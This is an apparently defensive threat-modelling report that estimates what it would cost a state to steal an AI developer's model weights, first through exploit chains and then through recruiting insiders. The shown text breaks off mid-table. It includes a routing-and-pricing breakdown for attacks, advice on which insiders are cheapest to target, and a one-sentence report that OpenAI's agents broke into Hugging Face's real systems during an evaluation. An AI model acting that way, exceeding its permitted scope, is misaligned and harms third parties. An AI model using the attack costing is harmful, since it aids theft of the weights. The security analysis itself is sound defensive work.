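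Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances, and an AI developer has many of these. At Crowdfense's price of $100,000 each, ten exploits for such devices would cost $1 million, a small sum for an intelligence agency.

### Which prices apply to an AI developer

A state could learn a lot from a researcher's phone, but the model weights are on servers. The table matches parts of a developer's systems with the closest items on Crowdfense's price list, as TrendAI reports it.

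| Part of the developer's systems | Nearest item on the list | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls and remote-access devices | Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix exploit | $100,000 |
| Staff laptops | Complete chain through desktop Chrome | $1.5 million |
| Email and document servers | Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint exploit | $250,000 |
| Linux servers | Exploit that gives an ordinary user full control | $100,000 |
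| Cloud servers | Escape from a virtual machine | $500,000 |
| Machine-learning software | None | No price |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others, and an escape lets an attacker break out into the machine underneath. The $500,000 offer is for escapes from two common products, VMware ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V. Some cloud companies have built their own systems to isolate customers, so the offer is only a stand-in for the price of escaping those. At TrendAI's 2024 hacking contest in Vancouver, prizes for escapes from VMware products were $150,000 to $250,000. Winners had to let the maker fix the flaw, which helps explain why a broker would offer more.

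Brokers list prices for products that many of their customers want to attack, and few organisations run the software used to train frontier models, so the lack of a price for that software does not show that it is hard to break. Ablon and Bogart's interviews suggest that researchers find flaws fastest in newer, smaller or less well-known software, where nobody has yet found the easy ones. A state would probably develop an exploit itself. Three specialists working for six months would cost $315,000 at the salary and overheads that Ablon and Bogart assumed.

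A zero-day exploit costs a state less if it can read the target software's source code. Google reported that Chinese espionage operators using BRICKSTORM malware went after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find flaws in those companies' products. If the source code for an AI developer's internal tools leaks, the developer may become cheaper to attack, even if the leak reveals nothing about its models.

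### When an attacker doesn't need a zero-day

Exploits for flaws with an available patch cost attackers little or nothing. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep their software up to date, and can use known flaws against the rest. Many operations, perhaps most, rely on known flaws.

State groups that use zero-days also use old flaws when they can. TrendAI describes a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access product that Ivanti patched on 11 February 2025. A group that Google links to China started using it in mid-March, when any customer that had installed the patch was safe. Google attributes a zero-day attack on another Ivanti flaw to the same group. If a developer had taken five weeks to install the patch, the $100,000 price of a zero-day for a network device would not have protected it, because the group could have used the old flaw instead.

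Stolen passwords can be cheaper still. Ellis cites two reports from 2025. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 16 per cent of its cases and with exploits of all kinds, including those for known flaws, in 33 per cent. Verizon found that 22 per cent of breaches involved credential abuse. These figures cover all sorts of victims, many of them poorly defended, so a state attacking a careful AI developer would probably need zero-days more often than the figures suggest.

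Zero-day prices matter only if a developer patches promptly and a stolen password isn't enough to log in. Otherwise, the price of access may be closer to the $55,000 i-Soon charged for a government ministry.

### Pricing one software route

Assume the hypothetical developer patches promptly and that no system can be accessed with a password alone. Suppose a state needs three exploits to reach the weights: one for a network device, one to take control of a Linux server and one to escape from a virtual machine. At Crowdfense's offers, they would cost $100,000, $100,000 and $500,000, or $700,000 in all.

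The operation may take a year, and any of the flaws could become public in that time. Let *P* be the price of all three exploits and *L* their average life in years. If the risk of losing an exploit stays constant and each replacement costs the same as the original, the state will on average buy 1/*L* replacements a year for each exploit it needs. Having all three ready for a year then costs:

cost = P × (1 + 1/L)

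The table uses two average lifespans for an exploit, the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found and Brown's estimate of one year. It also varies the price, from the cost of labour alone to the highest multiple of a broker's list price that a seller reported.

| Basis of the price | Three exploits | Ready for a year, 6.9-year life | Ready for a year, one-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only, $30,000 each | $90,000 | $103,000 | $180,000 |
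| 30 per cent of Crowdfense's offers | $210,000 | $240,000 | $420,000 |
| Crowdfense's offers in full | $700,000 | $800,000 | $1.4 million |
| Five times Crowdfense's offers | $3.5 million | $4 million | $7 million |

A state buying all three exploits for this operation should expect to pay between about $240,000 and $7 million, with $800,000 to $1.4 million as a reasonable middle estimate. The top of the range is the least certain because it applies one seller's claim about Zerodium's old price list to a different broker's prices. The labour row gives a minimum cost for a state that makes its own exploits, and leaves out the cost of failed searches.

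A price in the middle of the range would use most or all of the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 grade, so needing three zero-days could put the weights out of reach of many criminal groups. That price is only 8 to 14 per cent of an OC4 operation's $10 million budget. Even $7 million is about 4 per cent of the $167 million calculated earlier as the stolen model's lowest value. The price of exploits alone is therefore very unlikely to deter a state that wants this model.

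The estimate excludes the cost of the staff who would run the operation and the loss the state would suffer if the developer discovered an exploit in use. It assumes that the state buys the exploits for this operation alone and that the developer's defences make all three necessary. If the state could get past both the network device and the virtual machine with one employee's stolen login, it would need only the Linux exploit, and the total at Crowdfense's offers would fall from $700,000 to $100,000.

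## Adjusting exploit prices for AI systems that find and fix flaws

Brokers' prices reflect the work of specialists who find flaws and turn them into exploits. AI systems can now do much of that work, so a state may be able to make an exploit for less than a broker charges. Software makers can use the same systems to find and repair flaws, which shortens an exploit's useful life and forces an attacker to replace it more often. But a repair protects an AI developer only after the developer installs it, and AI also makes it easier to attack anyone who installs it late.

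### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. It gave access to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their products first.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the tests behind that decision. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a security flaw. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy discarded trivial reports. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw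 that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. It turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over a web page, so these exploits alone would not have given an attacker control of an ordinary user's computer.

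Other results are closer to what a state would need to reach model weights on a server. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploits that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, each combining two to four flaws. It also found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. It found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines that might help an attacker escape from one, but could not build a working exploit.

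Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and outsiders could check few of them in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports so others can later confirm that it had them at the time. Professional reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they examined.

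### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

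AISI cautioned that its test networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. This limits what the result implies about an AI developer, which should have people watching its network. The Decoder reported in May that AISI was building tests with active defenses.

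Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer software curl, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on his blog daniel.haxx.se, that a Mythos Preview scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

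He also noted that other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier flaws were gone before Mythos Preview searched the code. Its few findings in curl do not show that it would find little in code that nobody has scanned with AI, and Stenberg expects projects with such code to find a huge number of flaws. The curl result is encouraging for defenders, since an attacker who ran the same scan would have found very little to use.

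Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 per cent confidence interval, three to 13 months). Epoch was less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations in May were 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Earlier models might have found as many flaws with equal spending.

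Attackers have begun to use AI in the same way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The code contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, both typical of AI output. The exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack, but Google found it first and alerted the software's maker. Google also saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

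### Why a cheap flaw is not a cheap exploit chain

If a $20,000 search produces several dozen findings, most of them are still a long way from a working exploit chain, so the search's low cost does not by itself make Crowdfense's $500,000 offer for a virtual machine escape absurd. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes reports of possible flaws from flaws that the software's maker accepts as security problems, and both from flaws that an attacker can actually exploit.

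If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each OpenBSD finding cost at most $417 to $833 in computing alone. Someone then has to check the findings and discard duplicates and those with no security value. In an earlier project, Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, from which Pesoli and colleagues infer a success rate of about 20 per cent. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 were real bugs, so the rate was low because many of the bugs did not threaten security, not because the model made errors. An attacker would still have to discard those bugs. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports, at half an hour to two hours of expert time each, would add $255 to $2,545 to the cost of each accepted vulnerability.

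Building an exploit costs even more. In the same project, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude browser exploits, at about $2,000 each. They worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's security features. A broker's customer needs an exploit chain that works on real machines with every defence switched on, preferably on the first attempt, because a crash may alert the victim.

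The customer also pays for secrecy. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file partly to keep hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw. This suggests that a rival or the software's maker may well find an attacker's flaw by running the same model on the same code. An exploit that anyone can reproduce for $20,000 is worth less to a state that needs it to stay secret for a year. Maintaining the chain, as in Ellis's example, adds to the cost.

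AI will still limit what brokers can charge, since a customer who can make an equally good chain has no reason to pay more than it would cost to make. Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split, with simple reports becoming cheap and reliable chains remaining a separate, expensive product. When they published in May, Anthropic already had evidence that reliable chains might not stay expensive. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote that their main worry about Mythos Preview was its ability to combine partial exploits into complete chains.

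### Patching as the bottleneck

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI mostly moves the bottleneck in software security from finding flaws to handling reports of them. The scarce resource is now the people who must confirm each report, judge its importance, and write, check and release a repair. AI increases the number of reports but not the number of these people, and in open-source projects many of them are unpaid.

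By May 2026 the curl project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The reports were long, detailed and mostly good, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August so that its maintainers could rest. He later wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break had gone "fine". Even so, an outsider who found a flaw in early July had to wait about a month to report it, while an attacker who found the same flaw could use it at once.

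A large organisation can do better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Mythos Preview had identified 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla connected the model to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicate reports, tracking repairs and releasing updates.

AI can also write the repairs, but someone still has to check them. The Internet Governance Project describes an evaluation by Team Atlanta, which won an American government competition in automated software repair. The team tried ten combinations of AI models and coding tools on 63 real crashes. The best combinations now repair about 71 per cent of flaws correctly, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. About 20 per cent of the best combination's patches passed every automated check but were still wrong, often because they changed the program's intended behaviour or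 treated a symptom without fixing the cause. The team had to review all 630 patches by hand to find these errors.

Even a correct patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can try to exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 21 recent Windows patches and asked for exploits of the flaws they repaired. Mythos Preview produced eight that gave a user with few privileges full control. They cost $15,700 in all, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. In a similar test on 18 Firefox patches, the model built its first working exploit in under an hour. Repairs typically appeared in Firefox's public source code 19 days before the version containing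 them came out.

Delays in installing patches were less dangerous before AI. A 2020 Mandiant analysis found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 newly patched flaws. If a developer takes *I* days to install a patch and an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit from it, the developer is exposed for *I − E* days, or not at all if *E* is larger. Suppose the makers of the hypothetical developer's network devices release ten serious patches a year, and the developer installs each after a week (invented figures). An attacker who needs a month to build each exploit never gets an opportunity, but one who needs a day gets six days per flaw, or up to 60 days a year in which the network is open to anyone who can spend a few thousand dollars.

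### Security as a contest of spending

If AI finds more flaws the longer it runs, the side that buys more computing power may win. Drew Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* made this argument on 14 April 2026, a week after the Mythos announcement. The title refers to how some cryptocurrencies make computers prove they have spent processing power. Breunig's evidence was AISI's finding that models kept making progress on its simulated network up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Breunig concludes that defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend using them.

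A summary of Breunig's post on daily.dev gives the cost of one attempt at the network as $12,500. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success cost about $42,000. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours, which would cost about $2,100 at the $210,000 a year, including overheads, that Ablon and Bogart assumed. On these figures, AI labour was some 20 times as expensive as human labour in April. But an attacker with access to the model could buy AI labour and run many attempts at once without recruiting anyone. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often, so the figures have probably changed since then.

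AISI's result supports Breunig less than it first appears to, because the institute built its simulated network with a path through it, and extra tokens helped the model follow that path. Well-maintained software may have no such path, and the tenth scan of the same code should find less than the first, as happened with curl. Defenders also benefit from repairs that stop every attacker at once. Xiao and colleagues point out that software makers can remove whole classes of flaw by rewriting important components in safer programming languages, which attackers cannot undo by scanning more.

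Breunig's argument is more persuasive for software that changes often, since each new version may contain new flaws that someone has to find. According to the daily.dev summary, open-source software may also benefit because many users can share the cost of searching it for flaws. That depends on the users paying, and Stenberg complains that most companies that rely on curl do not.

### When attackers or defenders gain

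Let *c* be the attacker's average cost of finding and exploiting one flaw when nobody else is looking. Let *f* be the share of the attacker's flaws that defenders also find, and *g* the share of those that the AI developer has patched on its own systems before the attack. A fraction *fg* of the attacker's exploits will then fail, so the cost of each one that works is:

cost per usable exploit = c / (1 − fg)

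If defenders find 80 per cent of the flaws and the developer has patched 90 per cent of those, only 28 per cent of the attacker's exploits work, and each working one costs 3.6 times as much. If the developer has patched only 1 per cent, the attacker's cost rises by less than 1 per cent, and finding every flaw would hardly help. Roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's own findings had been patched in April. A defender with a long list of unpatched flaws should therefore hire people to patch them before paying for more scans.

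Anderson's defender, searching by hand, had only about a 1 per cent chance of having found the attacker's flaw. When both sides use similar models on the same code, this chance, *f*, should be much higher. It falls if the attacker has a better model or the defender never scans the software.

Access to the strongest models favours defenders at first, because companies such as Anthropic can choose who gets them, but the advantage doesn't last long. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July AISI had seen four publicly released closed models finish its 32-step network test, and that the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so once in ten attempts. A state can download Kimi K3 and run it without the safeguards or monitoring that a company would apply. An AI developer has a longer lead than most defenders because it can use its own models before releasing them. A state that steals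 such a model gains the same ability, and its next theft may cost less.

Thousands of organisations search Linux for flaws, but nobody outside the developer will search its internal tools, so *f* for those tools depends entirely on the developer's own effort. The developer has the source code, which makes searching easier. A state without the source code may have no copy of the program to examine, and if it obtains only the compiled version, it has to reconstruct the source first. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reconstruct source code well enough to find flaws in commercial browsers and operating systems. The developer therefore has the advantage in custom code if it scans the code regularly and keeps it secret, and an attacker has the advantage if the developer does neither.

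### Repricing the software route

The state attacking the hypothetical developer needed exploits for a network device, a Linux server and a virtual machine. Together they cost $700,000 at Crowdfense's offers, or $1.4 million to keep ready for a year if each lasts a year on average.

In the cheap-discovery case, the state makes some of the exploits with AI. If each takes one search on the scale of Anthropic's OpenBSD test, at $20,000, and two weeks of a specialist's time to make it reliable, at about $8,000, then each exploit costs about $28,000. That is close to the $30,000 that Ablon and Bogart estimated for human labour alone. AI therefore saves the state little money compared with doing the work by hand, but a great deal compared with buying from a broker. The state also needs far fewer specialists than it would by hand.

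Anthropic's April results suggest that AI could build the Linux exploit and might build the one for the network device, but not the virtual machine escape. A state using such AI would still have to buy the escape for $500,000. Later models may build all three, so the table shows both possibilities. In the fast-patching case, defenders find and repair flaws sooner, which shortens the average life of an exploit from a year to three months or one month. The cost of keeping all three ready for a year is still P × (1 + 1/L).

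| How the state gets the exploits | Price of all three | One-year life | Three-month life | One-month life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys all three | $700,000 | $1.4 million | $3.5 million | $9.1 million |
| Makes two with AI, buys the escape | $556,000 | $1.1 million | $2.8 million | $7.2 million |
| Makes all three with AI | $84,000 | $168,000 | $420,000 | $1.1 million |

If AI can build every exploit, cheap discovery alone cuts the yearly cost from $1.4 million to $168,000, an amount many criminal groups could afford. If the state still has to buy the escape, the cost falls only to $1.1 million. The price therefore depends mostly on the hardest exploit in the chain, and an estimator should first check whether current models can build it.

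Fast patching alone raises the cost to as much as $9.1 million, which is most of the $10 million budget of RAND's OC4 grade. That is only about 5 per cent of $167 million, the lowest value calculated earlier for the stolen model.

When both changes happen together and AI can build all three exploits, defenders would have to cut the average life of an exploit to about 23 days to bring the cost back to $1.4 million. In that time, someone has to find the flaw, the software's maker has to fix it and the developer has to install the patch. The last two steps alone can take most of the 23 days, judging by the 19-day delay for Firefox. If the state still has to buy the escape, cutting the average life to about eight months is enough to restore the $1.4 million cost.

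These figures assume that the state needs its exploits for a year. If it could build all three in a week and take the weights the next day, it would pay $84,000 once, and patches released later would not matter. The developer can prevent that by slowing the theft. Under the cap on outgoing data described earlier, copying the weights takes about 230 days. An attacker who needs the exploits throughout that time would have to replace each one several times if they last only a month.

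## Pricing the recruitment of an insider

A state may not need exploits if someone with access copies the files for it. No broker publishes prices for recruiting an AI developer's staff. The nearest evidence is what criminals have offered employees of other companies, what spies have received, and one well-documented theft from a company that makes exploits.

### What the attacker pays for

The payment to the insider is only part of the cost. The attacker first has to learn who has access and which of them might accept an offer, then approach those people. If one agrees, someone has to stay in contact, deliver the money and check that the stolen material is genuine, which intelligence agencies call handling.

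Most people will probably refuse. A refusal costs the attacker little if the person tells nobody, but a report may expose the recruiter and alert the developer. Let *a* be the cost of finding and approaching one candidate, *q* the chance that the candidate accepts, *r* the chance that they report the approach, and *D* the damage a report does to the attacker. Each approach then costs *a + rD* on average, and the attacker needs about 1/*q* approaches for each recruit. If *W* is the payment and *H* the cost of handling, then:

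cost per recruit = (a + rD) / q + W + H

Suppose, with invented figures, that each approach costs $100,000, one candidate in ten accepts, three in ten report it, and each report costs the attacker $1 million. Finding a recruit then costs $4 million on average. With a payment of $5 million and $500,000 for handling, the total is $9.5 million. If six in ten candidates reported the approach, the total would be $12.5 million, so a developer could add $3 million to the attacker's cost by getting more of its staff to report approaches, even if the same number accepted.

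The formula assumes that the attacker can keep trying after a report. If the first report ended the operation, the attacker's chance of recruiting someone before then would be *q*/(*q* + *r*), or 25 per cent when three in ten candidates report and 14 per cent when six in ten do.

### What criminals have offered employees

Criminals advertise for insiders, so some of their offers are public. According to Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security*, the security company Check Point found offers of up to $15,000 for access to organisations including Apple, Coinbase and the Federal Reserve. Cyber Security News reported that telecoms staff, who can help a thief take over a customer's phone number, could get $10,000 to $15,000, and that one scheme offered insiders at Russian tax offices $1,000 a week. According to *Pomstychtiví zaměstnanci vynášejí z firem citlivá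 data*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, a hacker paid an employee more than half a million Czech crowns (roughly $25,000) for a leak from the security company CrowdStrike.

These sums are small compared with the harm an insider can do. Hackers who said they had recruited call agents at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase may have cost it up to $400 million, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals recruiting insiders at specific organizations*. But the recruiters were mostly buying a login or a small favour, often from people on ordinary salaries. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists fraud, account takeovers and the manipulation of shipments among the uses of such access. Copying a frontier model is a much larger request and would be much riskier for the employee.

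Some recruiters offer a share of the proceeds instead of a fee. In September 2025 the BBC reported that the Medusa ransomware gang had offered one of its journalists, named Tidy, 15 per cent of a future ransom and then raised the offer to 25 per cent, as NCC Group recounts. The gang projected a ransom of up to tens of millions of pounds, and 25 per cent of even £10 million would have been £2.5 million. According to Rapid7, it also offered a deposit in bitcoin to show that it was serious. HaystackID's *MFA Fatigue and Million-Dollar Bribes* describes how Tidy consulted senior editors and pretended to be interested so that he could learn how the gang worked. The gang got no access.

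A state that wants to use a stolen model has no ransom to share, so it would have to pay from its own budget. It could afford far more than the advertised fees, which are only opening offers. Nobody knows how many employees accept them. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* cites a survey by Cifas, a British fraud prevention body, in which one in eight people had sold company logins or knew someone who had. The figure combines the two groups, so it doesn't give the share who would sell.

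### What the insider weighs

The economist Gary Becker offered a way to estimate the lowest payment a person would accept. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to be better off than they would be doing something else. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, including any satisfaction it brings, *p* the chance of conviction and *f* the punishment expressed in money. If *U* measures how much the person values a given sum, the expected value of the offence is:

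EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to *Y − pf*. An insider keeps their salary while stealing, so the offence has to bring in only enough to cover the expected punishment. If *s* is the money value of the satisfaction they would get from the theft, then:

lowest payment = pf − s

A person with a grudge has a positive *s* and will accept less, while a loyal person has a negative *s*, perhaps so far below zero that no payment would be enough.

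Becker counted the cost of prison as lost earnings plus the value the person puts on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence costs a high earner more. A researcher who earns $1 million a year and faces five years in prison if convicted would lose $5 million in pay, another $5 million from lower earnings afterwards, and five years of freedom, which they value at $5 million (all figures in this example are assumptions). With a 20 per cent chance of conviction, the lowest payment that would make up for the expected loss is $3 million. An administrator with the same access who earns $350,000 would lose about $8.5 million in all and might accept $1.7 million, so the attacker would do better to approach the administrator first.

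Becker showed that, in his model, certainty of punishment deters people more than severity does only if they like taking risks, though judges have long believed this is true in general. For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of conviction has the same effect as doubling the sentence. A developer cannot lengthen sentences, but it can improve its chances of catching a thief.

### The theft from Trenchant

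The best-documented sale by an insider is Peter Williams's sale to the Russian broker Operation Zero, mentioned earlier. Williams worked at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the United States and its allies, and had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. He stole eight exploit components over three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US government has since sanctioned Operation Zero.

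Williams approached the broker himself in April 2022, using a false name. *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day, describes contracts of $240,000 for the first item, $2 million for another in December 2023 and $500,000 for the last in June 2025. The broker generally paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked, and promised more if it kept working. In one contract Williams agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in total, but he received about $1.3 million.

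In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month and oversaw the internal investigation. The company dismissed one of his subordinates, who denies taking anything. Williams signed the $500,000 contract while the FBI was investigating, and sent the code days before he met FBI agents. He confessed in August 2025 when they showed him their evidence, including copies of his contracts. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, though prosecutors had asked for nine years.

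Williams admitted causing a $35 million loss, though the figure seems to come from his own estimate of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors sought that amount in restitution, but the court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, Zero Day reported.

The $1.3 million Williams received comes to about $160,000 per exploit, as noted earlier, and about $15,000 per month of his sentence. The full $4 million would have come to $500,000 per exploit and about $46,000 per month.

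The contracts behind the $160,000 average ranged from $240,000 to $2 million, and the average leaves out instalments that the broker had not yet paid. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* refers to "exploits or exploit components", so some of the items may have been only parts of exploits. Williams's lawyer said that Williams sold only the items he thought least likely to cause harm, so the average may not apply to Trenchant's best products. It is also a poor measure of the cost of recruiting him, because he volunteered.

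The $15,000 a month is not a wage Williams agreed to, since he didn't expect to spend 87 months in prison. He also had to forfeit the money. Becker's model gives a rough estimate of the risk he might have accepted. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Trenchant paid him more than $775,000 in 2024, so 87 months in prison would cost him about $5.6 million in pay. Counting only that loss and the forfeited $1.3 million, the thefts made financial sense if he thought his chance of being caught was below about 19 per cent. If he expected to collect all $4 million, the threshold rises to about 42 per cent. Both thresholds fall if he also counted restitution or placed any value on his freedom.

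Williams may well have thought the risk was low. He could see all activity on the company's secure network, and he later supervised the search for the thief. His motives are less clear. Prosecutors said he wanted a more luxurious life and pointed to the more than $2.25 million he earned lawfully in those years. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial difficulties. He sold his employer's secrets despite his high salary, and for less than he earned at work.

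### What spies have been paid

Governments have often paid spies much less than Operation Zero paid Williams. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, using a US defence research centre's database. Payment records exist for 50 of the 67 who began after 1989. Of these 50, 34 received nothing, 13 received between $1,000 and $100,000, and three received more. None received $1 million, although four earlier spies did.

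That doesn't mean most spies would work for nothing. Across the whole study, half of those who received no payment had been caught before they could deliver anything. Another quarter acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money. The study also covers only known spies, and those who were never caught may have had better handlers and higher pay.

*The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) notes that Stanislav Levchenko, a former KGB officer, grouped the motives for spying as money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Herbig found that the main motive was money for 37 per cent of the recent group, divided loyalties for 35 per cent, and resentment, usually about their treatment at work, for 15 per cent. In Becker's terms, many spies had a large positive *s*. A state that finds such a person might pay far less than the $3 million calculated for the researcher.

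An attacker may not have to search for insiders, because about 59 per cent of the recent group volunteered. This saves the cost of finding and approaching candidates, though some volunteers may be working for the other side's police. The authorities caught 28 per cent of the group before any information was passed on, and the FBI often posed as the buyer.

Detection usually came too late to protect a secret that a thief needs to copy only once. Half of the recent group spied for at least a year. The risk of arrest, even two years later, raises the payment an insider will want. But an arrest changes little for a state that already has the weights, except that future recruits may ask for more.

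### What differs at an AI developer

Pay is the most obvious difference. Most of the spies in Herbig's recent group were civil servants or members of the military, whereas even junior researchers at the leading AI companies earn around $350,000 a year. High pay raises the price of an insider, but probably not by enough to deter a state. A $10 million payment would be only 6 per cent of $167 million, the lowest estimate of the stolen model's value. High pay also does little to deter someone who acts from conviction. An employee who believes that the technology should belong to everyone might publish it for free.

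Employees can carry ideas out in their heads. In Herbig's study, memory made up 5 per cent of the methods the earliest group used to carry information, and 14 per cent after 1989. A stolen file leaves evidence, as in the American prosecution of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but a conversation may leave none. The lower chance of conviction reduces the smallest payment an insider would accept. For many ideas, the attacker could also hire the employee.

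Researchers change jobs often, which gives a recruiter many former employees to approach. They may also take material with them when they leave. Herbig describes a Lockheed engineer, Jeffrey Charlton, who was unhappy with his retirement terms and left in 1989 with classified documents about Navy programmes. He later offered them for $100,000 to FBI agents posing as buyers. But when a researcher leaves after a year, the attacker has less time to recruit them and get the files out, especially if the developer removes their access before they know they are leaving.

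Some employees have relatives in countries whose governments might threaten them. If *t* is the harm an employee expects from refusing, the lowest payment falls to *pf − s − t*, which can be zero or less. The attacker then need not pay the employee, but still bears the cost of making the threat and the risk that the employee reports it. Coercion was not the main motive of anyone in Herbig's study who began spying after 1979, and *Treason 101*, an older account of American espionage cases, also describes recruitment by coercion as rare. But both cover Americans, who are less likely than foreign staff to have close family whom the government concerned could threaten.

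### Suspicion by nationality

A developer could respond by keeping nationals of certain countries away from its weights. The argument for this is that the risk is real and the developer can't protect an employee's parents abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2008), an earlier edition of the defence study found that spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens with foreign ties. It also found that 65 per cent of American spies were born in the United States. These figures don't show how likely a foreign employee is to spy, because they leave out the far larger number of people with foreign ties who never spied.

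Barring people by nationality would exclude many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that three in every 1,000 employees from a particular country would steal secrets, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. A rule against that country's nationals would wrongly exclude 997 people for every three thieves it stopped. The developer would also lose talent, and some of the people it turned away might take their skills to the rival it was worried about. The rule might not have stopped Williams, who came from a close American ally and had worked for that ally's intelligence service.

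Suspicion may also make recruitment cheaper. An employee whose family is threatened is more likely to report it if they trust their employer to help. If they expect to lose their job or visa, they may keep quiet, which lowers *r* in the attacker's formula. Confidential help for threatened staff, and access limits that apply to everyone, would reduce the risk without singling people out by nationality. These measures can't eliminate the risk, because a government can still carry out a threat in its own country.

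### Fewer people with access, and two-person approval

If any one of the hypothetical developer's 50 people with access can copy the weights alone, the attacker needs to recruit only the person who would accept the least. Suppose one of the 50 would accept $1 million, another $2 million, and so on up to $50 million. The table shows what an attacker who knew everyone's price would pay. The second row gives averages for the case where the developer limits access to 15 of the 50, chosen at random.

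| People with access | One insider is enough | Two insiders must collude |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 million | $3 million |
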